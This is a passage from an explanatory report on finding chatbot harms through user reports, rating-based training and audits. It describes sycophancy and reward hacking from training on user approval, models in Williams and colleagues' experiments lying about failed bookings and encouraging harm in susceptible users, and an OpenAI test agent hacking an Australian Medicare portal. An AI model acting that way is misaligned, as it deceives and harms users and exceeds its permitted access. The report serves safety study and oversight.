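The derivation separates the two explanations. Suppose there are a million conversations and 1,000 reports. The 80,000 conversations about mental health produce 160 reports, or two per 1,000 conversations, while the average for all conversations is one per 1,000. The ratio of the shares is therefore also the ratio of the reporting rates, as Bayes' rule guarantees:

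share of reports ÷ share of use = group's reports per conversation ÷ average reports per conversation

A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, so:

share of reports ÷ share of use = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

The left side is at least β. If the group makes at most b times the average number of reports per harm, the expression in brackets is at most b. Dividing by it gives the result:

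relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

If b is 1.25, harmful answers are at least 1.6 times as common in mental health conversations as on average. If b is 2, the relative risk is at least 1, so the comparison does not show excess harm, because the whole difference could come from people who talk about mental health being twice as ready to report. "Reports per harm" also counts mistaken reports, so b must be large enough to allow for a group that complains more often about harmless answers.

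A company can't estimate b from the reports alone, but it could do so by auditing random conversations, including ones nobody reported. Without such evidence, it should publish the result for several values of b so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

The test can miss extra harm in a group that reports less than average. If people are ashamed to report conversations about mental health and make only half the average number of reports per harm, a relative risk of 2 produces an ordinary share of reports. Low reporting hid the extra harm in BlenderBot's adversarial conversations in the same way.

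The result also does not measure how common harmful answers are. A relative risk of 1.6 could mean 1.6 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations when the average is 1, or 16 when the average is 10.

The paper's experiments deal with groups of people, so applying its test to topics of conversation extends it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say that groups need not be demographic and could, for example, consist of everyone who received one batch of a medicine. But assigning a conversation to one topic is usually harder than assigning a patient to one batch, because a conversation can drift from homework to depression. The company should use the same method to assign topics to reported and unreported conversations, or the two shares won't be comparable. It should also count only one report per person about the same problem, so that one very upset user can't change the result.

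The 8% will change too. Dai and colleagues describe a study which found that posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A company that compared this year's reports with last year's use could mistake that kind of growth for growth in harm.

### Why the test must be sequential

Reports arrive over months, and a company that wants to know about a problem as soon as possible will check the figures repeatedly. An ordinary statistical test is designed for only one check. If a company applies a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm after each of ten equal batches of reports, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain. Waiting for a fixed number of reports would avoid this, but more people could suffer harm in the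 meantime.

A sequential test sets a stricter standard from the start, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks the reports. One version in the paper works like a series of bets. For example, an imaginary gambler doubts the claim that no more than 16% of reports will concern mental health in the long run. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report. One possible stake multiplies the gambler's money by 1.42 if the report concerns mental health and by 0.92 if it doesn't.

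If exactly 16% of reports concern mental health, the average multiplier is 1, since 0.16 × 1.42 + 0.84 × 0.92 = 1. The gambler then does not get richer on average, and the chance of ever reaching $200 is at most one in 200. Reaching $200 is therefore strong evidence against the claim. If the company tests 20 topics this way, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. The paper's version also adjusts the stake as reports arrive, which usually brings a true alarm sooner.

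Two simpler versions count the group's reports and raise an alarm when the count passes a rising threshold. One guarantees the error limit for any number of reports. The other is faster but relies on an approximation that can fail early, so the researchers made it wait for a minimum number of reports.

In the mental health example, therefore, a 16% share of a limited number of reports doesn't establish a β of 2. The next table uses the formula for the faster counting test, with 20 topics and a 10% limit on false alarms.

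| Reports so far | About mental health | Largest β the test supports | Relative risk if b is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | About 1.4 | At least 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | About 1.8 | At least 1.4 |
| No sampling error | 16% | 2 | At least 1.6 |

A company with 1,000 reports thus has evidence of a slight excess at best, even if it is right about b. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the tests tend to detect the larger one first, so a company should not be reassured when they have found nothing about a rare illness.

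### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. Doctors now know that the vaccines raised the risk among young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations, and entered the reports in the order they had arrived.

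With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The fast counting test needed 34 reports and the strict one needed 69. The betting test would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The flag for boys came later at least partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until that month. Studies that confirmed the pattern among young men appeared later and used more data.

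The researchers set β to 2 because they assumed no group would make mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. Under that assumption, a flagged group must have experienced some real harm. When they reran the betting test with β set to 3, it still flagged young men after 80 reports.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers knew which side effect to look for, whereas someone monitoring vaccines in early 2021 would have had to pick myocarditis out of many possible problems. The researchers suggest that case reports by doctors could have provided the clue. Similarly, someone who carefully reads individual reports about a chatbot might notice three similar complaints and propose a pattern to test.

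The mortgage experiment, which was harder, used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a loan. The researchers counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and they compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They had no real reports, so they simulated some under different assumptions about who would complain. Because they had the full data, they could check whether the first group flagged had suffered more of these harmful refusals.

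| Who reports most (betting test) | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People in financial difficulty | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

These are averages over 100 random orderings, although one run in the top row with β at 1.8 had not finished after 40,000 reports. Raising β by half increased the number of reports needed 11- to 26-fold. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate, which this kind of test allows.

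The betting test found badly affected groups even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The fast counting test was less dependable. In one setting, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. That result is odd, because neighbouring settings gave about 1.5, but it is a reason to investigate a flagged group before announcing discrimination.

The simulation also shows that a guess about b can easily be wrong. When everyone who had been refused a loan reported it, one group made 2.3 times the average number of reports per harm. When people in financial difficulty reported most, the highest ratio for any group was 2.7. A monitor who had assumed b was at most 1.5 would have been wrong in both cases.

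### Lessons from drug and vaccine safety

Doctors and patients often don't report drug reactions, even when they have an established place to do so. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of reactions. BlenderBot's estimated recall of at most about 4% is not far below the reporting rates that drug regulators have worked with for decades.

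People sometimes report severe harm more reliably than milder harm, but not always. Miller, McNeil and colleagues, in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), cite earlier findings that VAERS captured 47% of cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage, after rotavirus vaccination and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine. But Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. A chatbot company can't assume that it will hear about most deaths or serious injuries, and its users also lack a doctor whose job includes recognising and reporting a reaction.

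Reports can also increase without an increase in harm. In the European Union's database of drug reactions, an increase in reports seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions after legal changes that took effect in 2012. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which examines 20,854 German reports, lists media attention, changes in the law and how recently a drug came on the market as possible influences on reporting, but concludes that nobody can determine how much each contributed.

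Publicity could raise the ratio in the β test even if the chatbot has not changed. Suppose a chatbot company receives 1,000 reports a month, and 80 of them, or 8%, concern mental health, which matches the topic's share of use. A newspaper then describes a harmful conversation about depression, and 80 more users report similar ones. Mental health now makes up 160 of 1,080 reports, or 14.8%, and the ratio rises from 1 to 1.85.

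Unlike a drug regulator, the company knows when each reported conversation took place. If most of the new reports concern conversations from months before the article, the article has probably prompted people to report old harm. If they concern conversations since a recent update, the update deserves a closer look. Either way, the reports may be true, and the company shouldn't discard them because they followed publicity.

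Abraham and colleagues use models to try to correct public incident counts for delays in reporting, growth in use and media attention, which they measure partly through Google searches. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the reports. The researchers found that the models were not good enough to establish risk on their own. They recommend that experts use the models to place a problem in a broad phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". A chatbot company could do the same when its reports don't justify an exact rate.

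Drug safety researchers can also look for problems without data on use, by comparing the share of one product's reports that concern a particular event with the same share for other products. In *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, González Mariño (2026) called a pattern a signal only if there were at least three reports, the ratio of the two shares was at least 2, and the chi-squared value was at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate and does not prove that the product caused the event.

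Staff could use the same rule to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about the new version concern medicines, compared with 10 of 1,000 about the old one. The ratio is 3 and the chi-squared value is about 9, so this counts as a signal. Publicity that doubled every kind of report about the new version would leave the ratio unchanged. But if the new version attracted 1,000 extra complaints about its dull style, medicines would make up only 30 of 2,000 reports. The ratio would fall to 1.5 and the signal would disappear, even though just as many people were getting bad advice. Staff should therefore repeat the calculation without large groups of unrelated complaints.

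### Sharing reports between developers

Several developers may share a problem but each receive too few reports to notice it. For example, chatbots from four companies might confuse a new medicine with an older one that has a similar name. If each company receives two reports, none may investigate, but all eight together would be hard to dismiss.

Two proposals from 2025 would make it easier to pass such information on. Dai and colleagues report that Longpre and colleagues survey the law and policy on reporting flaws in AI systems, classify existing methods and provide a sample workflow with a reporting worksheet. A common worksheet would make reports to different companies easier to compare. Dai and colleagues consider this work a useful foundation, but not aggregated individual reporting in itself, because it doesn't include evaluating reports together and acting on the results.

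Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose a reporting system run by or with the government. The main AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report other problems voluntarily. A central office would pass each report to the agency with the relevant expertise, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. Developers and researchers would get access to anonymised information.

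Gailmard and colleagues want to start with few mandatory categories because vague or broad duties can overwhelm an agency with unimportant reports. Many everyday harms would then depend on voluntary reporting. The confused medicine names might not qualify as a severe event until someone had been badly hurt, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that starting narrowly could shift resources towards more speculative dangers. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a wider definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Their definition would cover a case where a pharmacist caught the chatbot's mistake in time.

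Developers have reasons to keep quiet, since a report could lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity. Gailmard and colleagues therefore suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. They point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension, and the public can see only anonymised reports. A similar rule for chatbots should still let injured users seek compensation, because otherwise it would protect the company at their expense.

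A shared database would still need figures on how much each chatbot is used. If one chatbot has 400 reports of bad medical advice and another has 100, the first still has the lower rate of reports if it handles ten times as many medical conversations. Gailmard and colleagues name this lack of base rates as an unresolved limitation of their proposal. Companies may regard usage figures as commercial secrets, but they could give the administrator rounded monthly totals by broad topic, using shared topic definitions. Report counts would still depend on how easily users can find each company's report button, so the administrator should also record where the button is and when a company moves it.

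## When users approve of harmful answers

Users report answers they dislike, but they enjoy some answers that harm them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings can therefore make those harmful answers more common. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. User ratings had influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it.

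### How ratings become a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

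Users have not yet rated a chatbot's new answers, so a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings they would give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer.

1. The researchers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers added extra examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data.
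2. They trained a small language model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart.
3. They trained the chatbot on this estimate together with scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from models trained on paid annotators' judgements. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the one with the best score for training.
4. They randomly assigned real users to different versions of the chatbot (an A/B test) and counted the hearts.

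Three versions differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the score goes up without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

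Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model gave justified refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that taught it to penalize refusals, but this helped only slightly.

### What a thumbs-up measures

A rating shows whether the user was pleased. Sometimes that is good evidence of the answer's quality, such as when a programmer runs the chatbot's code and it works. But someone who asks whether a quarrel was their sister's fault can't test the answer, and may well rate it on whether the chatbot took their side.

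*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

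In this invented example, a developer rewards a chatbot for user approval. A user writes that he has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels fine. The chatbot could give any of three answers, each with a quality score from experts and a predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The last three columns show each answer's combined score as the weight on approval rises.

| Answer | Quality | Chance of thumbs-up | 10% weight | 50% weight | 90% weight |
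|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk and urges him to call his doctor | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.86** | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Praises him and briefly suggests a doctor | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | **0.75** | 0.79 |
| Praises him | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 | **0.83** |

At a weight of 50%, the blunt warning has already lost, but the winning answer still mentions a doctor, so a reviewer who reads only that answer might see nothing seriously wrong.

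### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

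OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. These tests largely left out ordinary users who wanted encouragement for a bad idea.

The company released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

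#### How complaints exposed the fault

According to OpenAI, the new version of ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another said the chatbot insisted, after an hour of conversation, that they were a messenger from God.

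Dai and colleagues point out that some of the people who posted examples were testing the chatbot with silly or dangerous prompts. Others had noticed that it was doing worse at their ordinary work, including tasks with numbers.

OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

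User feedback thus helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. A thumbs-up records how one person felt about one conversation, but the people who complained could describe what was wrong, and many could compare their experience with other people's. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant until they see that the chatbot gave the same praise to a stranger's plan to sell excrement on a stick, another example in Georgetown Law's collection.

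It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer also blamed the update's initial system message. OpenAI did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have helped to separate these causes.

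#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
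- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on ratings could produce far worse behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

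In four settings, they designed the ratings so that harmful answers could earn approval.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing no mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Making the choice and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
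| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rated answers this way, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom disliked harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the background information it received about each user, and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

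A simplified example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of responsible advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone responsible advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets two. Giving each user the kind of answer they approve of gets all 100, so training favours it. The approval rate rises only from 98% to 100%, which a company would probably take for a small improvement.

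#### Why the remedies failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, one of which used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the trained model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in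 such weather.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem, as the trained models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples could even improve the scores of a model that still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A developer would have a better chance of catching openly harmful answers by checking conversations like those used in training.

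No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiments can't show how often such manipulation would occur in a commercial chatbot. The researchers did find similar behaviour in larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The result for the 2% requires only that some real users approve of advice that harms them.

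### Harmful conversations that Claude's users liked

*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence that such users exist. Two researchers at Anthropic and two outside co-authors examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to act against their values.

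To protect privacy, the researchers used software to classify and summarise the conversations. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases in its summary of the study.

| Potential harm | Severe example | How common |
|---|---|---|
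| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that relatives and government agencies are plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide who is right and who is wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

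These figures are rough. In a test, the first step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The table also counts conversations that could cause harm, whether or not they did. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

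#### How users rated the conversations

To study the ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the method, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, since they had no reason to object to a mistake they hadn't noticed.

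The comparison doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful answers, because nobody showed them a better answer to the same question. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't. The experiments on sycophantic advice measured people's reactions to such answers directly, which makes a real preference more plausible.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who give ratings may have changed. Better models may also make fewer basic errors, so fewer ratings are about those errors. In that case, training on ratings could become riskier as chatbots improve, because a larger share of the ratings would come from conversations where approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is harmful.

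#### Whether a preference model would correct the problem

Developers also train on preference models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to disempower the user, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers.

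The answers chosen by the preference model were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. Users seemed to like such answers, but the model neither favored them nor screened them out. The prompts were artificial, and the software that judged the answers sometimes rated similar ones differently.

### The case for using ratings

Ratings are still useful for finding obvious failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user who got broken code or an answer in the wrong language has no reason to rate it highly.

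Ratings are also cheap to collect and may reflect real use better than paid annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested the versions on the public. They recommend using the model to decide on releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly rewards a positive tone.

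There is also a moral argument against ignoring ratings whenever a company's experts disapprove of what users like, because the company then puts its own values in place of the users'. An adult may want a blunt verdict on a partner, or may be glad to let a chatbot write a difficult message. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that relying on someone else's judgement isn't necessarily harmful, and that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

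This argument is strongest when users know what they are choosing and bear the consequences themselves. It is weaker when the chatbot has misled them, because they approved of something they didn't understand. It also doesn't justify harm to people outside the conversation, such as the former partner who receives the message. If a user later regrets following the advice, the company can respect their judgement by giving the regret more weight than the original thumbs-up.

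### Safeguards for training on feedback

A company should keep reports of harm separate from satisfaction scores. Suppose 1,000 users rate similar answers about stopping medication, and 900 give a thumbs-up. Three of the other 100 write that a relative became seriously ill. Their votes barely affect the 90% approval rate, but their reports should go to someone who can investigate. The company should stop using such answers as good examples during the investigation. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that removing bad examples may not be enough, so the company also has to test the model after training.

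The company can also limit how ratings affect training. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only if the answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a bad answer isn't rewarded for its charm. In the blood pressure example, a minimum quality score of 0.8 would rule out both answers that praise the user, however much he liked them. A company could go further and leave thumbs-up ratings out of training for subjects such as health and relationships, where users often can't judge the advice at the time. It would still read the thumbs-down ratings, but it should check them before using them, because users also dislike justified refusals and unwelcome facts.

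Asking users again later would catch some harm that doesn't show up in their first ratings. *Who's in Charge?* recommends training on long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users periodically. For example, a company could contact 1,000 people a month after they gave a thumbs-up to advice about a relationship. If 300 reply, 120 of them followed the advice and 30 of those regret it, then a quarter of the people known to have acted on the advice regret it, even though they all approved of it at first. The true share could be higher, because the worst affected may not reply. The company should ask permission before sending a message that someone else in the household might see.

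Later ratings can also miss harm, because a user who still believes in a plot against them may remain satisfied for years. OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem. Continued use is no better a measure, since Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Experts therefore need to read a sample of highly rated conversations and check what the chatbot told people.

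Those experts should also be able to stop a release. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update, but their impression was vague and the company's numbers were favourable. Testers can make their objections harder to dismiss by attaching the conversations that worried them, and the company could require a named manager to answer each objection in writing before the launch.

A simple test can also measure flattery. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, quoted by Georgetown Law, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Testers could describe 200 quarrels twice, once from each person's side, and count how often the chatbot tells both people that they are right. If the old version does this in 20 quarrels and the new one in 70, the company has a reason to hold the update back even if users in the A/B test liked it.

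## Finding the harm that users do not report

Some users like a harmful answer and so don't report it. Others can't tell that it is wrong, are in no state to fill in a form, or asked for the harmful output on purpose. Sometimes the person who suffers the harm never used the chatbot. A better feedback button would help in few of these cases, so the company itself has to look for the harm.

### Why harm goes unreported

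Subtle errors go unreported because they look like correct answers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report allegedly contained AI-generated citations and a made-up legal quotation. A false citation has an author, a title and a year, as a real one does, so a user can tell it is false only by looking it up. The entry lists the developer only as "large language model developers", so an outsider who spotted the error could not have learned from the entry which company to tell.

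People in a crisis may be unable to judge a chatbot's answer or fill out a form. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs the chatbot to make it stop. ChatGPT correctly replies that no aircraft can do this. If it had agreed, the user would probably have taken the answer as confirmation. Automatic checks can also fail in such conversations. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT sometimes showed people content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

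People who misuse a system have no reason to report the harm, because they got what they wanted. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 that involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). A fraudster who fakes a director's voice has no complaint about the software, and the employee who obeys the voice may never learn which program produced it. Anonymous users had copied many of the programs used in these incidents from public websites, so no company could monitor their use. A chatbot company can look for misuse more easily because it can search the conversations on its own service.

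### How the Medicare case came to light

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody who could have complained knew about it. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

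The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No member of the public was using the agent, so no user could have reported the intrusion with a feedback button. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, acknowledged that the government's own systems had also failed to detect it.

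OpenAI found the intrusion while searching records of billions of test and training runs. It was looking for behaviour similar to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | 54 |
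| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI thus needed up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It wrote to an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A daily check is also too slow for a company that wants outsiders to report harm, because a report may concern an intrusion or someone in danger.

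At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised the company would notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI also extended its search back to November 2025.

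The same kind of search would suit a chatbot company. Once staff confirm one serious case, they can check old conversations for others like it. This requires the company to have kept the records, and it finds only harm that resembles known cases.

### Auditing a random sample

The company can look for unfamiliar kinds of harm by having people read a random sample of unreported conversations. The numbers in this example and in the one about overlapping sources below are invented.

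Users hold ten million conversations with a chatbot in a month. Reviewers read 10,000 of the unreported ones and find 12 with a harmful answer. This suggests a prevalence of 0.12%, or about 12,000 of the ten million conversations. Because 12 is a small number, chance could have changed it considerably, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.06% to 0.21%, or about 6,000 to 21,000 conversations.

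Finding nothing would not prove that the chatbot was safe. If 0.03% of conversations were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

An empty sample therefore makes a prevalence much above 0.03% unlikely. But 0.03% of ten million is still 3,000 harmful conversations a month.

To estimate the true prevalence to within about 20% in either direction, reviewers would need to find roughly 96 harmful conversations, which means reading 80,000 conversations if the prevalence is 0.12%. At three minutes each, this would take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. A company that only wants to find more examples can sample more heavily from conversations that a classifier scores as borderline, as developers do when they look for filter mistakes.

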